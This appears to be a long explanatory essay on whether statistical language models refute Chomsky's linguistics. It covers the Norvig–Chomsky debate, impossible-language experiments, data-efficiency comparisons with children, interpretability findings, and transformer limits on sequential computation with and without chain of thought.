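| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
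| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

Norvig says the formula and the table are exactly the same theory, so anyone who prefers the formula must have some other reason. In his revision, he added the condition that there are no more than nine justices.

If Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula gives 45 handshakes, but the table has no entry for ten. Norvig admits that the formula is more useful here, and that it might help with a theory of handshakes after a hockey game. If each of n players shakes hands with each of m opponents, the total is n × m. Someone who knows why the first formula works can easily adapt it to this case, while someone who has only the table has to start again.

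A defender of Norvig could reply that a trained model isn't just a table, because it can extrapolate. A program that looks for a simple curve through the ten points will find the formula and predict 45. But other curves also fit, such as the one we get by adding n(n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 9) to the formula. The added term is zero for every number up to nine, so the new formula matches the table too, but it predicts 3,628,845 handshakes for ten justices. Both formulas fit the data, so to choose between them the program needs a preference for simple rules, or some idea of what a handshake is.

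Norvig's own example therefore favours Chomsky. Two theories can agree on every recorded case and still differ on the next one, and a principle helps us choose between them. But this doesn't show that only people can find the principle.

### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig took his title from a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who described two ways of using data. In the first, data modelling, a statistician assumes that nature follows a fairly simple formula and uses data to estimate the numbers in it. For example, a doctor might assume that each extra gram of salt raises blood pressure by the same amount, then estimate that amount. Breiman thought 98 per cent of statisticians worked like this. In the second, algorithmic modelling, the researcher doesn't assume that nature is simple. A program fits a function to the data, however complicated, and the researcher judges it by how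 well it predicts new cases.

Norvig explains that Breiman objected to data modelling because its conclusions are about the formula, which may not match reality. If the real effect of salt is small up to some level and then rises steeply, the doctor's estimate is wrong for nearly everyone. Several formulas also tend to fit complicated data about equally well, and each may suggest a different cause.

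Norvig thinks Chomsky's real objection is to algorithmic modelling. Breiman was willing to give up a simple account of nature to get accurate predictions, but according to Norvig, Chomsky keeps the simple account and gives up on matching the data.

To illustrate the problem, Norvig takes Chomsky's theory that languages differ in a small number of on-off settings. One setting determines whether speakers can leave out a pronoun. Spanish speakers can say "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", while English speakers have to say "I'm hungry". But English speakers leave out pronouns too, as in "Can't complain", so Norvig concludes that a single on-off setting is too simple to describe the facts.

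Chomsky's side has a good answer to this. English speakers say "Can't complain" but not "I think can't complain", while Spanish speakers can leave out the pronoun in both positions. The languages really do differ, and a linguist who only counted missing pronouns could overlook the difference.

Norvig's argument about the verb "quake" is stronger. Dictionaries list it as taking no object, but he cites a real sentence, "It quaked her bowels". Linguists who divide sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical have to dismiss this one as a mistake or change their rules, and the new rules may allow many sentences that nobody would accept. A probabilistic grammar can give it a low probability.

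Norvig is unfair, though, when he writes that Chomsky studies what he "imagines that [speakers] should do" instead of what they do. Chomsky wants to describe what speakers know, and their slips don't change that knowledge. Basbøll, a collaborator of the statistician Andrew Gelman, is quoted in Gelman's *Chomsky chomsky chomsky chomsky furiously* (2013). He thought Chomsky was "onto something" about the choice between two ways of doing science, whether or not Chomsky was right about AI.

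### "I never, ever, ever fiddle"

Chomsky's doubts about probability go back to his book *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He was writing about Markov chains, which choose each word by looking at a fixed number of words before it. Take these two sentences, which Norvig uses to explain the problem:

- I never, ever, ever, ever fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment.
- She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment.

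A Markov chain that picks each word from the previous two has only "ever, ever" to work with when choosing between "fiddle" and "fiddles". The right choice depends on whether the subject was "I" or "she", which came earlier in the sentence. A chain that uses more words has the same problem once the speaker adds enough "evers", so no Markov chain can handle all of English.

Norvig accepts this, but says it counts only against Markov chains. A probabilistic grammar builds phrases out of other phrases and gives each option a probability. A tiny one is enough for these sentences:

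1. A sentence is "I never" plus phrase A (probability 0.5), or "She never" plus phrase B (0.5).
2. Phrase A is "ever" plus another phrase A (0.1), or "fiddle" (0.9).
3. Phrase B is "ever" plus another phrase B (0.1), or "fiddles" (0.9).

The probability of "I never ever ever fiddle" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045. The probability of "I never ever ever fiddles" is zero, however many "evers" the speaker adds, because phrase A cannot end in "fiddles".

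Norvig also points out that an ordinary grammar is a probabilistic one in which every probability is 0 or 1. Probabilistic models can therefore express everything ordinary grammars can, and a critic can only complain that they express too much, as Chomsky later did in his complaint about impossible languages.

*Syntactic Structures* also contains Chomsky's most famous sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Chomsky wrote that no English speaker had ever encountered either sentence, or any part of them, so a model based on past experience would have to treat them alike.

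Norvig reports that Fernando Pereira, later his colleague at Google, tested this with a model that sorted words into categories and learned from newspapers. It assigned Chomsky's sentence a probability 200,000 times higher than the reversed one. Since the newspapers might have quoted Chomsky, Norvig repeated the test with books from 1800 to 1954. His model was cruder, without word categories, but the sentence still came out about 10,000 times more probable.

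These models need a way to handle word pairs that never appear in their training text. In 1969 Chomsky called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion, mainly because he thought that any new sentence must have a probability of zero. The standard solution is smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one to the count of every possible word pair. Suppose "green" occurs 1,000 times but never before "ideas", and the vocabulary has 9,000 words. Smoothing raises the probability of "ideas" after "green" from 0 ÷ 1,000 to 1 ÷ (1,000 + 9,000), or 1 in 10,000.

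Pereira and Norvig refuted the claim that counting can't tell the two sentences apart, but they didn't show that being grammatical is the same as being probable. A common mistake is more probable than many correct sentences. Their comparison also works partly because both sentences use the same words.

Chomsky starts with a speaker, who already knows what to say. Norvig's strongest point about probability is that a listener has to work out from a noisy signal what the speaker probably meant. Suppose a sound fits "I scream" slightly better than "ice cream", by 0.5 to 0.4, but after "a bowl of" people say "ice cream" 50 times as often. The odds in favour of "ice cream" are then (0.4 × 50) to (0.5 × 1), or 40 to 1.

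Chomsky could accept all this and say that it describes how people use a language, not the knowledge of it that makes up grammar. The computational linguist Martin Kay made a related argument in a 2005 speech quoted on Language Log. He said that linguistics can list the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence, but choosing between them requires knowledge of the world. Statistics about neighbouring words stand in for that knowledge, so he called them an "ignorance model" and expected little from them. This was fair to the models of 2005, but Kay didn't foresee how much knowledge of the world a bigger model could learn from text.

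### Is there a proof that language can't be learned?

In 1967 E. M. Gold proved a theorem about learning a language from examples. Norvig describes it as a game in which a chooser picks a language and reads out sentences from it, and a guesser has to work out which language it is.

A simple set of languages shows why the guesser can't always win. Language 1 contains only the sentence "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", language 3 also has "ha ha ha", and so on. One more language, Endless, contains every string of "ha"s. The chooser repeats "ha" until the guesser says "language 1", then adds "ha ha" until she says "language 2", and continues this way. If she ever fails to name the current numbered language, the chooser never adds a longer sentence, and she gets that language wrong. If she always names it, she keeps changing her guess forever, although the language is Endless.

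Norvig says Chomsky and others took Gold's theorem to mean that children must have an inborn language organ. Norvig was answering an argument that Chomsky didn't make at MIT.

Two years after Gold, J. J. Horning proved that a learner can succeed with probabilistic grammars. In Horning's setup, unlike Gold's, sentences come at random with fixed probabilities, and the learner may be wrong by some very small amount. The learner can therefore draw conclusions from sentences that don't turn up. Suppose a speaker of Endless stops after each "ha" with a probability of one half. A quarter of the sentences then have three or more "ha"s. The chance of hearing 100 sentences with none that long is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion, so a learner who has heard none can safely rule out Endless.

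Norvig is right that Gold's theorem doesn't show that language is inborn. Parents don't choose their sentences to trick their children, and children don't have to get every sentence right. But Horning's theorem doesn't show that children learn language by statistics either, because the learner it describes might need far more sentences than any child hears.

Chomsky also argued that nobody could seriously believe a child learns a billion settings in a childhood of only 100 million seconds, or about three years. Norvig replies that a single sentence can change many settings at once. He thinks adults do know billions of facts about their language, such as that people call an important football match "the big game" and not "the large game". Chomsky's argument about time fails, but a child still has to learn from far less language than today's models do.

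### Plato and the tides

The weakest part of Norvig's essay is about Chomsky's philosophy. He compares Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, an American television host who said nobody can explain the tides. When critics pointed to the Moon, O'Reilly asked why there is a Moon. Norvig says Chomsky likewise cares only about deep "why" questions, which science can't answer. But science often answers "why" questions. The Moon's gravity explains why there are tides, and Chomsky wanted the same kind of explanation for language.

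Norvig also calls Chomsky "perhaps a bit of a Mystic", because Chomsky had compared inborn knowledge of language to Plato's idea that we remember what we learned in an earlier life. A Language Log reader objected that Chomsky thinks the knowledge comes from the physical structure of the brain, and also noticed that Norvig had originally written just "a Mystic".

Liberman remembered a 1965 lecture in which Chomsky said that Plato's theory of learning was the only adequate one so far. The philosopher Hilary Putnam protested that Chomsky surely wasn't proposing reincarnation. Chomsky answered that reincarnation was a better hypothesis than anything psychologists had come up with since. Liberman thought Chomsky liked to shock people.

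A fairer version of Norvig's complaint is about evolution. According to *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016), Chomsky wouldn't discuss how evolution had produced the inborn capacity for language, and said this wasn't his job as a linguist. He later worked on the question with the biologists Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch.

### Two questions, two winners

In June 2022 Steven Pinker, whose question had started the argument at MIT, debated language models with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker separates two questions. The scientific question is whether people think and speak as models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, do. The engineering question is whether making such models bigger is the way to build better AI. He notes that an aeroplane can outperform a bird while working differently.

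Pinker thought the answer to the scientific question was no. GPT-3 had learned from half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. Children's early speech is also very different from what a half-trained model produces.

He was sceptical about the engineering question too, and thought "general intelligence" was a meaningless concept. Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about a computer that simulates Albert Einstein at a thousand times normal speed. He argued that anyone would call this superintelligent, so whether people can build one is "merely" an engineering question. Pinker objected that there are so many possible theories that a thousandfold increase in speed makes almost no difference. Aaronson answered that the machine would have Einstein's talent for finding the right ones even at normal speed.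 This is a good answer, although Pinker also pointed out that experiments wouldn't go any faster.

Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show what it could do. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people were soon using it for all three.

Norvig clearly had the better argument on engineering. Statistical methods worked, and Chomsky's mathematical objections applied only to the simplest of them. On science, Chomsky was right that a model can match what people say without explaining how they do it, and Norvig's table of handshakes illustrates this. But Chomsky was too quick to conclude that such models are of little use in finding an explanation. Liberman compared them to the microscope and the telescope, which let scientists see new patterns without explaining them.

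Only the engineering question bears on whether machines can outperform people.

### Norvig after ChatGPT

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defended their view that the leading language models were already AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but that people could program to do any kind of calculation. Later computers improved on the same idea. Language models were full of flaws too, but they could work in dozens of languages and do tasks their designers had never thought of.

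The article also answers Chomsky, who had written that year that language models have "ineradicable defects" because they work so differently from human reasoning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two kinds of criticism. Some critics say that a system that passes every test still isn't intelligent unless it works in a particular way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this and say that if passing isn't enough, someone should write a better test. Other critics predict that a method won't work, and a system that passes a good test proves them wrong.

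This is the right standard for judging performance, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's question about how people use language. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also overstate what neural networks can do when they write that a network can learn from examples to approximate any function a computer can compute. A large enough network can represent a modern cipher, for instance, but nobody knows a practical way to train one to decode messages from examples alone, and the cipher's security depends on this.

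Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, was unconvinced. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), he placed the article in a long tradition of premature claims. He began with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a single summer.

Norvig later said in Info-Tech Research Group's podcast *AGI Is Here* that he doesn't really like the term AGI, because everyone means something different by it. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a particular moment. He thinks people in 1990 would have called today's chatbots AGI, but the technology came gradually and everyone got used to it. He would rather work on making AI more reliable and safer. He thought models still needed better reasoning and a better connection to the physical world, but expected developers to get there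 by improving current methods rather than starting again.

Norvig also admitted that the success of language models had surprised him. When he started graduate school in 1980, he thought that grammar and the meanings of words would be manageable, and that the hard part would be working out what goes on in people's heads. Instead, developers started with something close to a blank slate and trained it on billions of words. "And it worked," he said, though he thought nobody had really expected it to. In 2011 he had recommended probabilistic models that covered syntax, meaning and context, and praised grammars with phrases built in. The models that succeeded had much less built into them than either he or Chomsky had thought necessary.

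## Can a statistical learner master human language?

ChatGPT was a far stronger challenge to Chomsky's position than the statistical models he had criticized in 2011. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) replied to its admirers in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay published in The New York Times that March. Ian Roberts is a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull was an AI director at a technology company. Much of the essay is about morality and the nature of thought, but it also makes two claims about language that researchers can test.

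The first claim was that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Impossible languages have rules that no human language uses, such as making a sentence negative by changing its third word. Chomsky holds that universal grammar stops children from acquiring them in the normal way.

The second claim was that these programs can describe and predict but never explain. If you let go of an apple, you can describe what happens ("The apple falls") or predict it. To explain it, you also have to say what would have happened otherwise, for example that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that because the programs can't explain English syntax, they may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". The sentence means that there is no point in talking to John, but a program might take it to mean that John won't talk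 to anyone. Current chatbots read the sentence correctly.

The claim about impossible languages matters to linguists because a learner that picks up every pattern equally well can't help explain why human languages have some patterns and lack others. But learning languages that people can't is a strength in a machine, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't identify anything that people can do and machines can't.

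### Scrambled English

The essay linked to one experiment as evidence, run by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers in 2020 on an older type of neural network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) thought such a sweeping claim needed more support. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, they made twelve impossible languages from BabyLM, a collection of English texts that imitates what a child might hear and read. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, from scratch five times on each language.

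| Language | Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Messy his he bookshelf very cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One random order for all sentences of the same length | Bookshelf he very his messy cleans |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of three words | His he cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Full reversal | Every sentence backwards | Bookshelf messy very his cleans he |
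| Counting | The verb's ending becomes a marker, S, four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

They measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average penalty per word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffling was hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. Reversed English came much closer to ordinary English, and the counting languages were closer still, with differences that Kallini and colleagues call "quite minimal". The models predicted a marker best when it came straight after the verb. They also learned to put it four words later, but less well.

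The ranking makes sense if GPT-2 most easily learns patterns among neighbouring words. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together, which linguists call information locality. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, while shuffling it separates them.

### What counts as learning?

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They pointed out that a random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, so any learner would do badly. A fixed shuffle uses a different random order for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning dozens of languages at once. GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as well as English. Bowers and Mitchell argued that any such success shows that the model doesn't learn as people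 do.

The linguist Tim Hunter found a problem with the counting test too. Hunter (2024) explains in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that linguists contrast counting with rules based on phrases. Kallini's group contrasted it with putting the marker right next to the verb, which is easy for any learner. A fairer comparison would move the marker away from the verb in both languages:

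- Counting: He clean the bookshelf with glee S.
- Phrases: He clean the bookshelf S with glee.

In the second sentence, the marker comes after the verb's object, no matter how many words the object has. If models learned this rule much more easily than the counting rule, they would have the same learning bias that linguists attribute to people.

The two sides also disagree about what it means to learn a language. Bowers and Mitchell ask whether a model can learn an impossible language at all, while Kallini's group compares how fast and how well it learns. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) argue that human language learning is also a matter of degree.

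How well a system learns impossible languages seems a better standard than whether it can learn them at all, because people can learn impossible rules too. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) cite a 2003 study in which volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Chomsky's side can reply that the volunteers solved it as a puzzle, without using the brain's usual language areas. If so, learning an impossible language doesn't by itself show that a learner is unlike a human.

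### More languages and bigger models

English might be a special case, so Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (*Anything Goes?*, 2025) repeated the shuffling experiments in twelve languages, using translations of the same sentences. In eleven of the twelve, GPT-2 learned the real language better than every scrambled version of it. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring words made no significant difference. But mildly scrambled English was easier to learn than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic. A program that sorted real languages from impossible ones by their perplexities scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

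*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, by Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), reports a much worse result. They altered nine languages in six ways each, and the real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but reversing whole sentences made only two harder.

This result is weaker than it looks. A tiny difference counts as much as a large one, and most of the learning curves nearly coincide. One of the six changes only swaps the first and third words, which leaves most of a long sentence unchanged. Training details also seem to matter a lot. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), reversed English ended with more than twice the average penalty of ordinary English, though each language had only one training run.

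All these experiments used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage by which each change raised perplexity.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
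| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable, and that this supports Chomsky. But the Qwen models had been trained on up to 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text before they saw any scrambled English. An English speaker can learn to read English backwards, but that doesn't show a baby could acquire backwards English as a first language. Size may also not be the main cause of the larger models' success, since most of the improvement comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, and the penalty for a fixed shuffle hardly changes between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

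The "equal facility" claim is wrong for languages that separate related words, but nearly right for languages based on reversal or counting. Chomsky and his co-authors overstated their case, but language models can clearly learn a wider range of languages than linguists believe children can.

### Structure or word order?

A more direct test is whether models learn the rules that real languages do have. Linguists often use English questions for this. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, you move "will" to the front. This statement has two of them:

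The dog that will chase the cat will bark.

To turn "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into a question, a learner has to move the "will" that belongs to the main clause, which gives "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?" A learner who moves the first "will" instead gets "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" As in Chomsky's sentence about eagles, the listener has to know which words form a phrase. Children hardly ever choose the rule of moving the first "will", although most of the questions they hear fit both rules.

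In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained neural networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a wrong one based on word order. The networks learned the wrong rule. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues made the test more realistic in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023) by training two kinds of network, including a transformer, on transcripts of speech to children. Both became good at predicting what adults say to children, but their behaviour on questions fitted the word-order rule better than the correct one.

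That looked like good evidence for an inborn preference. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) then changed the training task, using McCoy's sentences to train a model to predict every word, as developers train ordinary language models. It learned the correct rule. Futrell and Mahowald think it learned from indirect evidence, because statements also contain phrases inside phrases, and a learner that has to predict every sentence does best with one grammar that covers both statements and questions. The result shows that a model can learn the rule without anyone building it in, but not that it could do so from what children hear, since the sentences were artificial.

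### Can models do a linguist's job?

Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote that these programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax. The linguists Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes tested this by giving models problems like those linguistics students get. They asked for tree diagrams of sentences such as "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology", which has one clause inside another. They also made up small languages, so that the answers couldn't be in the models' training data, and asked for the rules behind their sounds. OpenAI's o1, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, did far better than the other models. It drew correct trees and worked out many of the sound rules.

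Other linguists have tried to trick models into making mistakes. Elliot Murphy and colleagues told models to pretend that "glart" means both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing someone, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. In 2026 they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the answer Murphy's group wanted. It added that the answer could change if the verb works like Spanish "gustar", where the person who is pleased isn't the subject.

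They acknowledge that one prompt doesn't prove much, and they warn that a model might analyse sentences with one mechanism and write them with another. People are like that too, since most fluent English speakers can't draw a tree diagram. But analysing sentences is an intellectual task in its own right, and the essay was wrong to treat it as beyond these systems.

Judged by performance, a statistical learner can master human language. The best models hold long, coherent conversations in many languages, and the mistakes linguists now find tend to involve sentences that few people would ever say.

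### A hundred million words

Children still learn from far less. BabyLM's 100 million words are roughly what an English-speaking child has met by the early teens. The Qwen2.5 models read up to 18 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is 13.5 trillion words, and

13,500,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 135,000.

The model was trained on 135,000 times as many words as a person encounters in childhood. The gap is even larger if we count only the years when children learn to speak, because Yang and colleagues estimate that a child encounters about 10 million words in the first two to five years.

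The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which has only text. A child can see the dog a parent is talking about, and can ask for things and find out whether the words worked. Evolution has also shaped the child's brain, while a new model starts from random settings.

A separate question is how much of the text a model needs. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on 100 million words or fewer. In the first round, the winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. In many of these tests, a model must choose the grammatical sentence from a pair like "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The best entry of 2024, GPT-BERT, learned by both predicting the next word and filling in blanks.

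A model can therefore learn a great deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But entrants in the early rounds could train their models on the same text hundreds of times, and models trained with more computing generally scored better. For 2025 the organizers limited training to ten passes over the text. These models also know far less about the world than a chatbot does, and can't hold much of a conversation.

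Some researchers have tried to give models an inborn head start. McCoy and the psychologist Tom Griffiths first trained a network on many small artificial languages to give it useful expectations about grammar. Bowers and Mitchell say this didn't help the network learn much more efficiently. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with artificial structures based on ideas about universal grammar. With or without that preparation, the models learned English more easily than shuffled English.

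People are much better than machines at learning language from little data. This is a limit of current methods, and it matters most for the thousands of languages with little written text. It doesn't limit how well a machine can use English, because a machine can train in a few months on more text than a person could read in a million years.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that models like GPT-3 are serious theories of human language, and better ones than Chomsky's followers have produced. They learn grammar from text without having one built in. They also make precise predictions. For example, a 2022 OpenAI model predicted how acceptable people find sentences such as "Someone laughed the man", and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with people's ratings.

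Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, rejects this in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. One rule at issue concerns the word "and". English speakers can say "What did Ann buy and sell?" but not "What did Ann buy bread and sell?" Children learn this kind of rule despite hearing few relevant examples, but the ChatGPT of early 2023 and four earlier models failed on it. This is good evidence that those models learned differently from children, though later models may well do better.

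Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz argued in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) that a model that needs thousands of times more text than a child doesn't solve Chomsky's original puzzle of how children learn so much from so little. Like Pinker, they compared language models to aeroplanes, which don't show how birds fly. They also argued that a scientific theory has to be something people can understand.

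Piantadosi is right that language models have shown a general-purpose learner can acquire a human grammar without having much of it built in, at least with enough text. For decades many linguists thought this was impossible. The result matters for AI even though, as his critics rightly say, a model isn't a theory just because it predicts well. Norvig's table of handshakes also predicts well without being a theory.

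Futrell and Mahowald take a position in between. They think linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and that language models don't replace it. But they reject the inference that a system trained on strings of words can learn only facts about strings. They point out that people learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that people know only about sounds. They think the models' success shows that an inborn bias could be a soft preference, which evidence can overrule, instead of a fixed list of permitted grammars. Such a preference might also be useful outside language.

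They also answer the aeroplane comparison. Sharks find prey by sensing electricity, and dolphins by listening for echoes. If dolphins were scientists and came across sharks whose brains were easy to read, they would learn a lot about hunting by studying the sharks.

### Looking inside

This only works if people can interpret the models, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that they may not be able to. He said that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem ages ago. On that view, a network works because it doesn't follow any rule that a person could state.

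This is too pessimistic, at least for grammar. Kallini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence twice, once with a singular subject and once with a plural one. They copied part of the model's internal state from the plural run into the singular run and checked whether the model now predicted the plural marker. By repeating this at each position and in each of the twelve layers, they traced where the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural. This information stays at the subject's position for about three layers, then moves to the word just before the marker. The models trained on counting languages worked the same way, which may be why counting was hardly any harder for them.

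Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) did something similar in much larger models, with about eight billion parameters. They found internal patterns that represent grammatical concepts such as plural or past tense, many of them shared across quite different languages. When they removed the shared patterns, they could no longer reliably read the grammatical information from the model's internal state. They could also alter the grammar of the model's translations by changing those patterns. Nobody had programmed these categories into the models, yet they correspond to ones that linguists have used for centuries.

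Results like these meet the standard that Chomsky and his co-authors set with their apple example. A researcher can predict what the model would have written if its internal state had been different, then change that state to check. This explains only a small part of what the model does, and finding out whether human brains work the same way requires evidence from people. Still, linguists can now examine and alter the internal workings of a system that uses language well, which they could never do with a child.

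## Do today's methods have a ceiling of their own?

A machine that has mastered language might still fall short of people at other tasks because of how language models work. Unlike a fundamental limit, this limit would last only until someone changed the method. Sometimes a small change is enough, such as letting the model take notes.

### A fixed amount of work per word

A transformer sends text through a fixed number of layers, and one run through all of them, called a pass, produces one token. Each layer works from the results of the one before, so a pass can do a huge number of calculations at once but only a limited number in sequence, however long the text is.

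This is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the last. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of objects that keep swapping places. Suppose five people have a room each, and a text lists who swaps with whom:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Eve |
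| Ann and Cat swap | Cat | Ben | Ann | Dan | Eve |
| Cat and Eve swap | Eve | Ben | Ann | Dan | Cat |
| Dan and Ben swap | Eve | Dan | Ann | Ben | Cat |

A light switch is easier to follow than a series of swaps because the order of the flips, unlike the order of the swaps, doesn't matter. If a text lists every flip, a network can count them all at once and check whether the total is even.

A network can save time on swaps by working in pairs. It combines swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement and, at the same time, swaps 3 and 4 into another, then combines the results, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. But a longer list needs more rounds, while the number of layers is fixed. Most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this problem for five or more objects, though nobody has proved it. (In technical terms, they believe the complexity class TC⁰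 is smaller than NC¹.) If they are right, every transformer fails in a single pass once the list is long enough. Merrill and colleagues show that the same limit applies to following chess moves in some notations and to working out what a computer program does.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports on small transformers trained to combine rearrangements of five items in one pass. Models with two layers could follow about 8 steps, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

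Much bigger models can do worse, because nobody has trained them for this. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked a model with 27 billion parameters to combine two rearrangements. It got 3 out of 100 right when it had to answer without writing anything down first, and 96 when it could write out its intermediate steps. The theorem can't explain the low score, since a two-layer network can learn to follow eight steps.

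### Taking notes

Chain of thought helps because the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap, so the next pass can read it and apply just one more. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from a chain of a given length. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
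|---|---|
| No chain | Only what a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| About log n | Hardly any more |
| About n | Also the five-room problem, and others with a fixed number of possible situations |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n³ | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and so run any program, if its chain of thought can be arbitrarily long. These theorems show that the right settings exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the longest chains are probably impractical with a large model.

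He and colleagues checked that the models rely on their notes. With a written chain, their small transformers solved every problem of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to one in sixty, the same as guessing. Models that wrote down only every second step also did no better than guessing.

A model that can write and run a program to trace the swaps doesn't need to follow them itself. Lee wrote a simple program that traced 1,000 swaps in about a quarter of a millisecond.

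The limit on a single pass has held, but developers have bypassed it. People have the same weakness. Hardly anyone could follow 1,000 swaps in their head, but most could with a pencil and enough patience.

### "Hallucination Stations"

A widely reported claim that AI agents can never be reliable also rests on the limit on a single pass. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model does the same amount of computation on every prompt of a given length. A small Llama model performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was an equation or a request to explain renewable energy.

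Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model performs roughly N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the size of the list of numbers that represents each token. Some tasks need more steps than that. For example, multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. They conclude that a model given such a task "will unavoidably hallucinate", and that a second model can't reliably check the answer. Months later, Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* brought the argument to a wider audience.

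The theorem is mistaken because it includes the computation from only one pass, while a model that writes a 10,000-token answer makes 10,000 passes. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve any problem that takes n³ steps, where n is the length of the input.

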